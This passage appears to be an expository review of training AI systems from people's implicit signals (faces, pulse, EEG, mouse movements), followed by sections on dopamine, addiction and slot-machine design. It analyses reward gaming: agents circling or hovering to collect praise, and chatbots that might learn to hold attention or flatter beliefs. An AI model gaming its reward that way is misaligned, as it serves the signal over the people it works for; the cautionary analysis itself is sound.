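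Researchers have also used smiles as a reward for exploration. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) had five people explore a simulated maze by car for about 11 minutes each. They trained a network to predict from the view ahead how likely a driver was to smile. Their self-driving car imitated a human driver's steering and received a bonus for directions in which the network predicted a smile. For comparison, they gave another copy of the car a bonus based on predicted calm, following McDuff and Kapoor's earlier method. Each car drove for 2,000 seconds in total, restarting from a random place after every crash.

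| Car | Average time before a crash | Average area covered before a crash | Area covered per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 13.8 m² |
| Imitation and predicted calm | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 10.9 m² |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² |

The calm bonus again made the car safer, but it covered less ground per second. The car with the smile bonus covered the most area per run, which Zadok and colleagues interpret as better exploration. But it covered slightly less ground per second than the car that only imitated, so it covered more per run because it crashed less often. The crash counts are also small, between 23 and 38 per car, and are weak evidence on whether smiles made the car more curious.

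### What a face or a pulse reveals

These experiments assume that a face or a pulse carries information about how someone feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and how specific that face is to the emotion. They found the link much weaker than most people believe. One analysis they discuss covers 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional events, and its intensity correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion.

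Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion. This gap matters for a system that learns from faces. Suppose a viewer is displeased 10% of the time, and scowls during 20% of the displeased moments and 5% of the others. Then the viewer would be displeased during only 0.02/(0.02 + 0.045) = 31% of the scowls. The other 69% might come from concentration or bright light.

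People's expressions also depend on whether they are interacting with someone. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight smiled in the way that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many people consider a sign of genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. A person alone with a robot may therefore be pleased with it without showing it.

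In the same journal issue, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner take a more optimistic view. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of both articles, they argue that the usual list of six emotions is too short and that faces are only part of the evidence. They count more than 20 emotions, which people express with the face, voice and body in ways that vary with culture and situation. They expect machine learning on large datasets to show how much we can learn from these signals together.

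Later studies support them in part. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions had very similar meanings across cultures. But people can agree on what a face means and still be wrong about what the person feels. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, even trained actors posing for photographs in response to detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency.

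Both sides of this debate think that context matters, which is a problem for a fixed rule such as "a smile is worth one point". It is less of a problem for Cui and colleagues, whose network only had to learn how faces change around good and bad events in one setting, not to name emotions. Even a weak correlation can be enough when a system collects many reactions, but the designers have to check it again in each new setting.

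The pulse has a similar limitation. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of how the heart, breathing, sweat glands and other bodily systems respond to emotion. On average, 59% of the measures increased across emotions, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. More recently, *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found bodily states that occurred more often during some emotional film clips than others. However, its participants were all healthy older adults, and they all saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may explain part of the result.

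A car that learns from a driver's pulse may therefore learn to avoid excitement as well as fear. A driver who loves fast bends may have the same small pulse as one who is terrified of them, and the car would learn to avoid bends in both cases. The effort of steering could have a similar effect.

The choice of driver matters too. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) measured the difference between drivers' highest and lowest heart rates as they came to a stop. This difference grew by about 1.2 beats per minute for each additional metre per second squared of peak braking, so braking at 6 rather than 2 metres per second squared would add less than five beats per minute. The effect was smaller in older drivers, who also rated the same braking as more comfortable. Here the pulse seems to reflect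 a real difference in comfort, and a car trained on older drivers might brake too hard for younger passengers.

### Work since 2025

Recent robotics research mostly uses people's reactions more modestly, to notice that something has gone wrong. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot system that watches for errors in real time, using the user's facial movements, speech and direct feedback, along with information about the error. It detected errors faster than a system that waited for the user to report them, and users preferred it. Such noisy signals are probably better used to detect errors than as a reward, because a robot that misreads a frown can ask what is wrong, while a learning system that misreads one may change its behaviour for the worse.

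Researchers also now compare their detectors on shared data. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) reports that the 2025 round of this competition used 101 sessions in which 42 people worked with a social robot or a voice assistant. That round distinguished between errors from the system's perspective and errors from the user's. This is useful because a robot can fail without bothering anyone, or annoy someone while doing what its designers intended.

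Other work uses signals from users instead of observers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they asked chatbots 1,336 questions, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Adding these signals to a reward model raised its accuracy at predicting which answers people preferred from 55% to 64%. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight language models, the improvement in answer quality nearly tripled. This is a substantial gain from data that people produce without trying. But a chatbot's answers affect where its readers look, so a system trained on such signals for long enough might learn to hold attention rather than inform.

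*PulseRide* (2025) describes a safer use of a user's signal, in a powered wheelchair that learns to control its user's exertion. The wheelchair measures the person's resting heart rate and range, then sets personal boundaries between moderate and extreme effort, which become part of the reward. The wheelchair is supposed to change the user's pulse, so the signal is very close to the goal. Because the target is a range, the wheelchair also has no incentive to push the signal ever higher, whereas a machine that maximized smiles would. This approach suits exertion because doctors can say how much is too much, but it is harder to apply to happiness.

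*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses nearly the same method as McDuff and Kapoor, with brain signals recorded at the scalp instead of a pulse recorded at the finger. The researchers recorded 20 people in two driving scenarios, trained a network to predict their brain responses and used the predictions to reward a simulated car, which then drove more safely. But the network works only for the scenario it was trained on, so a new kind of road would require new recordings.

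## Brain signals that mark a mistake

A small pulse or a frown can have many causes, so a machine that learns from them may confuse a mistake with a fast bend in the road or bright sunlight. A more specific signal is the error-related potential, a brief, characteristic change in scalp voltage when a person notices a mistake. Researchers have used it to train game-playing agents and simulated robot arms, and have begun to try similar signals on AI-generated pictures and speech.

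### From a voltage to a reward

In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), the average voltage near the top of the head dipped at around 200 milliseconds on error trials and peaked near 300 milliseconds. Trials without an error showed no comparable pattern. But participants pressed a button only on error trials, so the movement may explain part of the difference.

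The brain's response to a mistake occurs across different tasks and senses. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) notes that it follows errors people see, hear or feel, and that monkeys produce something similar. It also occurs in people who are only watching, so it can be used as a signal from observers.

To use the brain's response to a mistake, researchers have to recognise it after a single event. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) filtered EEG recordings to keep only slow waves and extracted the two seconds around each robot action. The researchers trained a network, the decoder, to estimate the probability p that the person had just seen a mistake. To see whether it worked on a new person, they trained it on eleven people and tested it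 on the twelfth. It was usually right 70% to 90% of the time, though for some people it did little better than chance.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, turned this probability into a reward:

brain reward = 0.5 − p

total reward = task reward + α × brain reward

The feedback weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. The signal lowers the reward for an action that was probably a mistake, raises it slightly for one that was probably correct, and leaves it unchanged when p = 0.5.

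Suppose α is 0.3 and the decoder is wrong 20% of the time, giving p = 0.8 when it detects a mistake and p = 0.2 when it does not. If a robot arm swings too close to a bottle and the person watching sees this as a mistake, the arm has an 80% chance of receiving 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.09 and a 20% chance of receiving +0.09, for an average of −0.054. The average is +0.054 for a correct action. A perfect decoder with the same two outputs would always give −0.09 for a mistake and +0.09 for a correct action. The decoder's errors therefore shrink the difference by 40% but do not reverse it, so an arm that tries many actions can still learn from the signal.

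As with the taxi's viewers, this works only if the decoder's errors are random. A decoder that consistently confused surprise at a sudden movement with noticing a mistake would teach the arm to move slowly. Also, as with scowls, most alarms are false when mistakes are rare. If five of 100 actions are mistakes, this decoder flags, on average, four of them and 19 of the 95 correct actions.

Xu and colleagues designed their method to tolerate such errors. Five people watched an agent make a move every 1.5 seconds in three simple games. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another. This is useful because someone has to label the mistakes to train a decoder, and a designer who can label them for a new game has little need for brain signals. Before training the agent, the researchers showed people sample games and used their decoded reactions to model how an expert would play. Rewards based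 on this model made the agent learn 2.25 times as fast and reduced the number of human judgements needed by about 76%.

### Robot arms

In a November 2025 study, Kim, Shin and Jang used a harder task. A simulated arm with seven joints had to pick up an object from a cluttered table and carry it to a goal. The task reward covered only success and collisions, which gave the arm little to learn from. The researchers trained the arm for 250,000 steps at each feedback weight.

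| Feedback weight | Success rate (± spread) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward alone) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The best result, at a weight of 0.3, is 0.15 above the result with the task reward alone, but the spreads are around 0.4, and Kim and colleagues do not say how many runs these figures cover. If the spreads are standard deviations over five training runs per setting, the difference has a standard error of about 0.26 and could easily be chance. Over 60 independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.08 and the gain fairly convincing. They repeated the experiment at a weight of 0.3 with decoders for 12 people, five runs each, and report faster learning for nearly all of them, which is better evidence. They also conclude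 that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the average number of collisions rose at 0.1 and 0.2.

At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the lowest success rate. The researchers suggest that a large weight amplifies the decoder's errors and makes the arm overcautious. Similarly, the car trained on pulse signals barely moved when calm was weighted too heavily.

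The July study by Kim, Shin and Lee found a clearer benefit on a similar task. Late in training, the success rate was 0.00 with the task reward alone, 0.39 with the brain signal and 0.54 with a detailed handwritten reward for following an ideal path. The best of three weights was 0.7, well above the point at which performance fell in the November study. The July study also used a different formula, 1 − p, which never gives a penalty. Designers apparently have to find a new weight for each task and formula, which requires a separate measure of success.

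A more basic limitation of both studies is that nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, the researchers replayed brain recordings from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched recordings to the arm's movements. If they used a rule that defined the arm's mistakes, the useful information came from that rule, and the brain recordings only added noise. The studies would then show that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoder's output, but not that a person's brain signals can give it information its designers had not already specified.

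Work with fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the front of the brain, does use people's reactions to the agents themselves. Santaniello and colleagues found that participants considered watching an agent less mentally demanding than steering it, which supports the claim that such feedback takes little effort. But in *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), most models transferred poorly to new people and new tasks, and the researchers had not yet used the signal to train an agent.

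### Predicting a driver's surprise

An error-related potential comes after the mistake, which may be too late for a car. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* therefore uses the P3 instead, a peak in scalp voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected. In one scenario, people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a car that braked without warning. Their P3 was larger when they had to brake themselves than when software braked for them.

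The researchers' network predicts from images of the road whether a strong response will follow, and it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simulated car then lost up to one point per step in scenes where the network predicted a strong response. For comparison, the researchers also used ordinary RLHF, based on 2,000 choices between pairs of driving clips that three people spent about ten hours making.

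| Training method | Driving score, emergency braking (out of 100) | Driving score, left turn (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human signals | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| RLHF from choices between clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking is large. The advantage over RLHF is much less certain, because each method had only five trained cars and their scores varied widely.

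The P3 also measures surprise and effort rather than disapproval. In these scenarios, the unexpected events were mostly hazards, so avoiding them made the car safer. On an ordinary street, a hot-air balloon might surprise a driver who isn't at all surprised by a car that habitually follows too closely.

### Judging a chatbot's answers

A cursor jumps the wrong way at a definite moment, but a chatbot's answer unfolds over many words, and it may not be clear when, or whether, it has gone wrong. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decoder trained on cursor movements would also work in conversation. Two people first watched a cursor jump toward or away from a target, and the decoder learned to distinguish these jumps with 67% and 64% accuracy. The same people then listened to an AI complete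 sentences with words that ranged from expected to strange, such as a soup that tasted of mould. The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to these words.

This pilot was very small, but it suggests that a decoder that detects wrong movements may not detect wrong words. An unexpected word also isn't necessarily a bad one, since a correct answer may surprise someone who was mistaken. The chatbot also influences the listener whose brain signals determine its reward, so if it is rewarded for avoiding signs of error, it could learn to say what people already believe.

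*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a simpler judgement. Ten people each rated 130 AI-generated images as satisfactory or not, and a decoder predicted the ratings from their brain activity with 81% accuracy. The researchers then used the decoder to control an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator made a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%.

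Much of that gain could come from the extra attempts. If each attempt independently had a 65% chance of satisfying the person, and the system always stopped after a success, two attempts would succeed 88% of the time and three 96%. Zhang and colleagues argue that simple retrying cannot explain the steady improvement over successive rounds, but they compared the final images only with the first ones. A fairer test would have compared them with images made after the same number of prompt rewrites without the brain signal. The researchers designed the system for people who cannot speak or type, and it could still be valuable to them, although all the participants were healthy.

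Mouse movements are far easier to collect than brain signals. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* compared how much mouse and eye data each help to predict people's preferences and to train chatbots on those predictions. An AI judge scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 10.

| Signals used | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Average improvement in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
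| Eye movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Both | 64% | 0.19 |

Adding eye movements made the reward model slightly better at predicting preferences, but the chatbots trained on it were worse. The researchers suspect that training picked up noise in the webcam data. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll through them and are more likely to reach the end of an answer they like.

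### Rewarding or correcting?

An error signal shows that a move was wrong but not which move would have been right. In a game with two moves, that is enough, because if left was wrong then right was correct. With four moves, three possibilities remain. If each of a robot arm's seven joints could only turn either way or stay still, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and an error signal would rule out one of them. In practice, the arm can generalise from one movement to similar ones, but it still has to find a better movement by trial and error.

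A correction is more informative than an error signal. A person who guides the arm around the bottle shows it one good movement, which leaves it much less to search for. But corrections take effort, and people can often recognise a bad movement without knowing a good one. It may be best to combine the two, using an error signal to determine when to ask for help. Zhang and colleagues do something similar, using the brain signal only to determine whether to revise an image and a language model to determine what to change.

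Praise can also guide an agent by showing which actions to repeat. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER is the best-known system of this kind. A person watches an agent and presses one key to praise it and another to punish it. Because people take time to react, TAMER spreads each key press over several recent actions. It learns to predict the person's feedback, then chooses the action predicted to earn the most immediate praise, which means its discount factor γ is zero.

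This short-sightedness is useful because people praise so much. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who trained TAMER agents gave more praise than punishment. In an earlier study by other researchers, 16 of 18 trainers did so even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent usually performs worst. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a Tetris experiment in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that played terribly.

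### How praise can teach an agent to go in circles

Imagine a robot one step from a door. Its trainer gives it 1 point for every step toward the door and ignores all other steps, and the session ends when it goes through. Going through earns 1 point. But the robot could also step back, which costs nothing, then step forward again for another point, and repeat this forever. That is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

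At γ = 0.5 this is 0.67, so the robot goes through the door. At γ = 0.9 it is 4.7, so the robot steps back and forth and never leaves. If the trainer took away a point for each step back, the robot would no longer gain reward by stepping back and forth.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They tested it with feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it could reach the top of one. When agents counted future praise in full (γ = 1), each person's feedback led to the worst possible performance. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five were going in circles. At γ = 0.99, feedback from 18 of the 19 people still led to the worst possible performance. In all 19 cases, the agent collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than when it ignored future praise (γ = 0), but did worse at the task. These people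 had trained short-sighted agents, though, and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones.

The trainer in the door example probably gives each point to tell the robot it made the right move, but the robot treats points as something to collect. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) distinguishes three possible meanings of such feedback: a reward for the immediate result, a judgement of whether the action fits the behaviour the trainer wants, or a judgement of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. TAMER relies on the trainer to have already taken the future into account. If the trainer instead praises only arrival at the goal, TAMER learns badly because it doesn't give enough weight to the later rewards that earlier steps lead to.

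A short-sighted TAMER agent avoids the circles, but it learns only which moves its trainer likes, not what they are for. It therefore cannot find a better route by itself or work out a detour when the usual one is blocked. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that TAMER fails to learn as environments become more complex, partly because people give different feedback in similar situations.

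*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found a way to let agents look further ahead. The agent starts the task again after reaching the goal and can earn more praise, so it no longer has a reason to delay. In simple tasks, this reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. But the problem returned when agents concentrated their learning on situations close to the current one, as they may have to in larger tasks.

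The same arithmetic applies to brain signals. With the formula 0.5 − p, every step that looks harmless earns a small bonus. If p is 0.2 and the feedback weight is 0.5, the bonus is 0.15 per step, and an endless series of such steps adds up to 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15 at a discount factor of 0.99. If success ends the run, a robot arm might collect more reward by hovering harmlessly than by finishing. This may partly explain why the arm in the November study rarely succeeded at that weight, though Kim and colleagues attribute the low success rate to noise. If a designer removed the bonus and used only the penalty, −p, the arm would gain by ending the run as soon as possible, even by crashing if a crash also ends the run.

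## Electrodes, dopamine drugs and gambling machines

Animals and people can get stuck chasing a reward signal, much like a robot arm that hovers to collect small bonuses and never finishes its task. Yudkowsky's euphoria drug was hypothetical, but researchers have triggered reward signals in real brains since the 1950s. Their results suggest that such a signal can keep an animal or a person coming back even when it gives them little enjoyment, and sometimes even when it harms them.

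### Rats at a lever

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds sent brief pulses of current into a rat's brain as it wandered around an open field. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner then studied rats that could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, 1954). Some of Olds's rats pressed it up to 5,000 times an hour for 24 hours without rest (Macmillan, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, textbook illustration).

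The current did nothing for the rats' health or survival, but *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of this research, reports that rats choose it over food and water. The review also describes a "priming effect", in which a rat works especially hard just after receiving strong stimulation.

By contrast, an animal that has eaten enough normally stops looking for food. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber and Yee, 2025) argues that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, below awareness, and depends on what the body needs. On this view, a sweet taste is only an early proxy for nutrition. An electrode bypasses digestion, so the body has no obvious way to register that it has had enough.

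Lever presses measure how hard a rat will work for stimulation, not how the rat feels when it gets it, though popular accounts soon described the stimulated region as the brain's pleasure centre. X-rays suggested that the first rat's electrode was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that nobody definitively verified this.

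### The patient with a button

The few human cases are important because people can describe what stimulation feels like. The American psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of severely ill patients. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that some patients in deep despair smiled, talked and giggled during stimulation, but that their symptoms returned when it stopped. Heath then gave a few patients buttons so they could stimulate themselves.

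The best-known of them is a 24-year-old man called B-19. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying to change his homosexuality. Scientific American reports that he pressed the button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session, while Gizmodo reports 850 presses in three hours. They may be describing different sessions. Both report that he did not want to stop.

It is less clear whether B-19 enjoyed the stimulation. Heath reported that it gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". But according to BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 expressed no delight in the sensations, and Heath wondered whether he was poor at expressing his feelings. The psychologist Kent Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and doubted that the presses were evidence of pleasure.

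Retellings that treat the number of presses as a measure of bliss therefore exaggerate, though Heath did report that B-19 felt some pleasure. The case of one depressed man, described mainly by a psychiatrist who hoped the treatment would work, is not enough to show how closely pressing tracks pleasure. Better evidence comes from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger that plays a large part in the brain's response to reward.

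### Dopamine and surprise

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys that were receiving drops of juice. The neurons did not simply respond to juice. Their activity followed the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

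Suppose a monkey sees a light before each trial. It receives eight drops of juice on the first two trials and none on the third, and its learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | +8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 3 |

The neurons would fire strongly on the first trial and less strongly on the second, although the juice was the same. On the third, their activity would fall below its usual level when the juice should have arrived. If the monkey instead received eight drops every time, the error would shrink toward zero, so a reliable pleasure can produce very little of this signal.

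As an animal learns that a light predicts juice, the burst of dopamine activity moves from the juice to the light. Robinson and Berridge (2024) note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that dopamine neurons often respond more to a learned cue than to the reward. This may help explain why the sight of a syringe or a casino can be so powerful.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use the same kind of error to update their predictions, and a simple example shows how this could go wrong. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. If a drug guaranteed an error of at least +4 with every dose, then at a learning rate of 0.5 the expectation would rise by at least 2 each time, however little good the drug did. Real brains are more complicated, but a learner could come to overvalue something in this way even if it never turned out better than expected.

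### Wanting without liking

Many researchers once believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this in rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. If dopamine caused pleasure, rats without it should have stopped licking their lips at sweet tastes.

Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. When researchers instead stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats sought and ate more food but did not show more signs of enjoying it.

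Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the motivation to seek something, rather than liking, the pleasure of having it. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) reports that a large, widely distributed brain system generates wanting, while a smaller set of "hotspots" generates liking.

In humans too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about rewards in general.

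Robinson and Berridge recount an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any noticeable effect. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. The drug was influencing their behaviour although they felt neither pleasure nor a conscious desire for it.

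Robinson and Berridge use these findings to explain addiction. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and to anything associated with them. Wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. The change can last for years, so a cue may cause a relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Most users apparently avoid this change. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of people who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use.

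Other researchers put more weight on distress. They think people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue because stopping makes them miserable. Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens, but point out that cocaine users can relapse without much withdrawal. People might use a product compulsively because its cues attract them, because it relieves a discomfort it has helped to create, or for both reasons.

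Researchers also disagree about how often wanting and liking separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that dopamine drugs can affect one without the other, but treats this as an exception, because people normally want things that they value. That seems right for most of life, but it is much less certain for products that designers have tested and adjusted to bring people back.

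The distinction between wanting and liking affects which signals an AI designer should trust. Clicks, return visits and hours of use resemble lever presses, so they are mainly evidence of wanting. Facial expressions might be better evidence of liking, as they are in rats, though human adults' faces are much harder to interpret than a rat's response to sugar.

### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's drugs

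Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow and difficult. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The largest study with a directly comparable group covered 3,090 patients at 46 centres in the United States and Canada, about two thirds of whom took dopamine agonists. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues screened all the patients for four disorders in the previous six months, according to their abstract, which CTV News reproduced. MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* gives the rates for each disorder in the two groups.

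| Disorder | Patients on dopamine agonists | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| At least one disorder | 17.1% | 6.9% |

When less severe problems were included, 6.4% of the patients on agonists had a gambling problem. If the drugs explain the whole difference in the table, they caused compulsive buying in about 43 of every 1,000 patients who took them.

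The study did not assign treatments at random, so some of the difference could have other causes, but the association remained in an analysis that included patients' age, other medication and family history of gambling problems. The disease itself is a poor explanation for the association. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that 17.5% of 103 untreated patients screened positive for at least one such disorder, a rate similar to that of healthy people, and that none met the full diagnostic criteria.

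The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes a French study that followed 411 patients over time. Impulse control disorders became more common with higher doses of dopamine agonists and longer treatment, and gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the drugs. This makes it considerably more likely that the drugs are a cause. According to Penn Medicine, early case reports also describe these disorders in people who took the drugs for restless legs or fibromyalgia.

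In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues examined the records of a much larger group, 55,235 Swedish patients, but found only 29 diagnosed with gambling disorder after starting treatment. Doctors probably miss most cases. In a smaller American study, also reported by MDedge, 23 of 165 patients had a current or past disorder of this kind, but doctors had identified only ten of them before the study. One woman, who said she was a churchgoer and did not believe in gambling, was spending $200 a week on lottery tickets, which she said were like a magnet.

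Her case illustrates wanting something without approving of it. But these studies did not measure enjoyment, and Anthony Lang, a neurologist who worked on the large study, told CTV News that some patients seem to enjoy the behaviour at first, before it becomes disabling. The evidence therefore shows that changing dopamine can produce compulsive behaviour, but it only indirectly supports the idea that wanting is separate from liking.

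Compulsive behaviour does not always make people want to give up its cause. Mary Martin, a patient interviewed by CTV News, gambled obsessively while taking a dopamine agonist, but the drug also allowed her to walk again, and she said she would not trade it.

### How gambling machines keep people playing

A gambling machine can affect the player's dopamine only through what the player sees and hears. One of its main features is an unpredictable reward schedule. Suppose a machine pays ten credits at random, on an average of one spin in ten. The expected payment is one credit per spin, so each win produces a prediction error of +9 and each loss an error of −1, even for someone who knows the exact odds. If the machine paid on every tenth spin, a player could learn the pattern and the errors would disappear.

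Random payments also make it harder to know when to stop. On the predictable machine, a missed payment shows that something has changed. On the random one, the chance that the next 20 plays all lose is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so even a long losing streak is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Gambling machines also produce near misses, which are losing spins that look almost like wins, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just above the line. If each spin is independent, a near miss doesn't make the next spin any more likely to win. But *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, reports that players find near misses more arousing, more motivating and more frustrating than ordinary losses. In 10 of 11 studies, near misses went with large skin-conductance responses. A system rewarded for arousal would therefore have an incentive to frustrate people.

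The most deceptive feature is the loss disguised as a win, which is common on machines that let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* describes a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win.

Over a session, this can make losing seem like winning. Imagine 100 spins at 20 cents each, for a total stake of $20:

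| Outcome | Spins | Average payment | Total paid | Celebration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real win | 10 | $1.40 | $14 | Yes |
| Loss disguised as a win | 20 | $0.15 | $3 | Yes |
| Ordinary loss | 70 | $0 | $0 | No |

The player loses $3 overall and loses money on 90 of the 100 spins, yet the machine celebrates 30 times.

*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes experiments in which Mike Dixon and colleagues measured players' skin conductance. Wins produced larger responses than losses, and large wins produced larger responses than small ones. In a 2010 experiment with novice players, Dixon and colleagues found that responses to disguised losses were about as large as those to real wins, and clearly larger than those to ordinary losses.

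These responses show that the body can react more to a machine's celebration than to the financial result. A gambling machine that adjusted its own display to increase players' skin conductance could therefore end up presenting losses as wins, even if no designer intended it. The responses show arousal rather than pleasure, however, and they don't prove that players believed they had made money.

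### Design or vulnerability?

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, tested whether the celebration itself changes behaviour by varying the sounds on a realistic simulator. In one condition, disguised losses came with the usual positive sound and ordinary losses with silence. In the other, both came with a negative sound. The researchers measured how long people paused before the next spin, since players tend to pause longer after a win. With the negative sound, the pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses.

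This is good evidence that design affects how people play, because the same people responded differently when only the sound changed. But a difference in pauses does not show that design causes compulsive gambling. Laboratory sessions are short, and researchers cannot ethically cause gambling disorders to find out which machine is most addictive.

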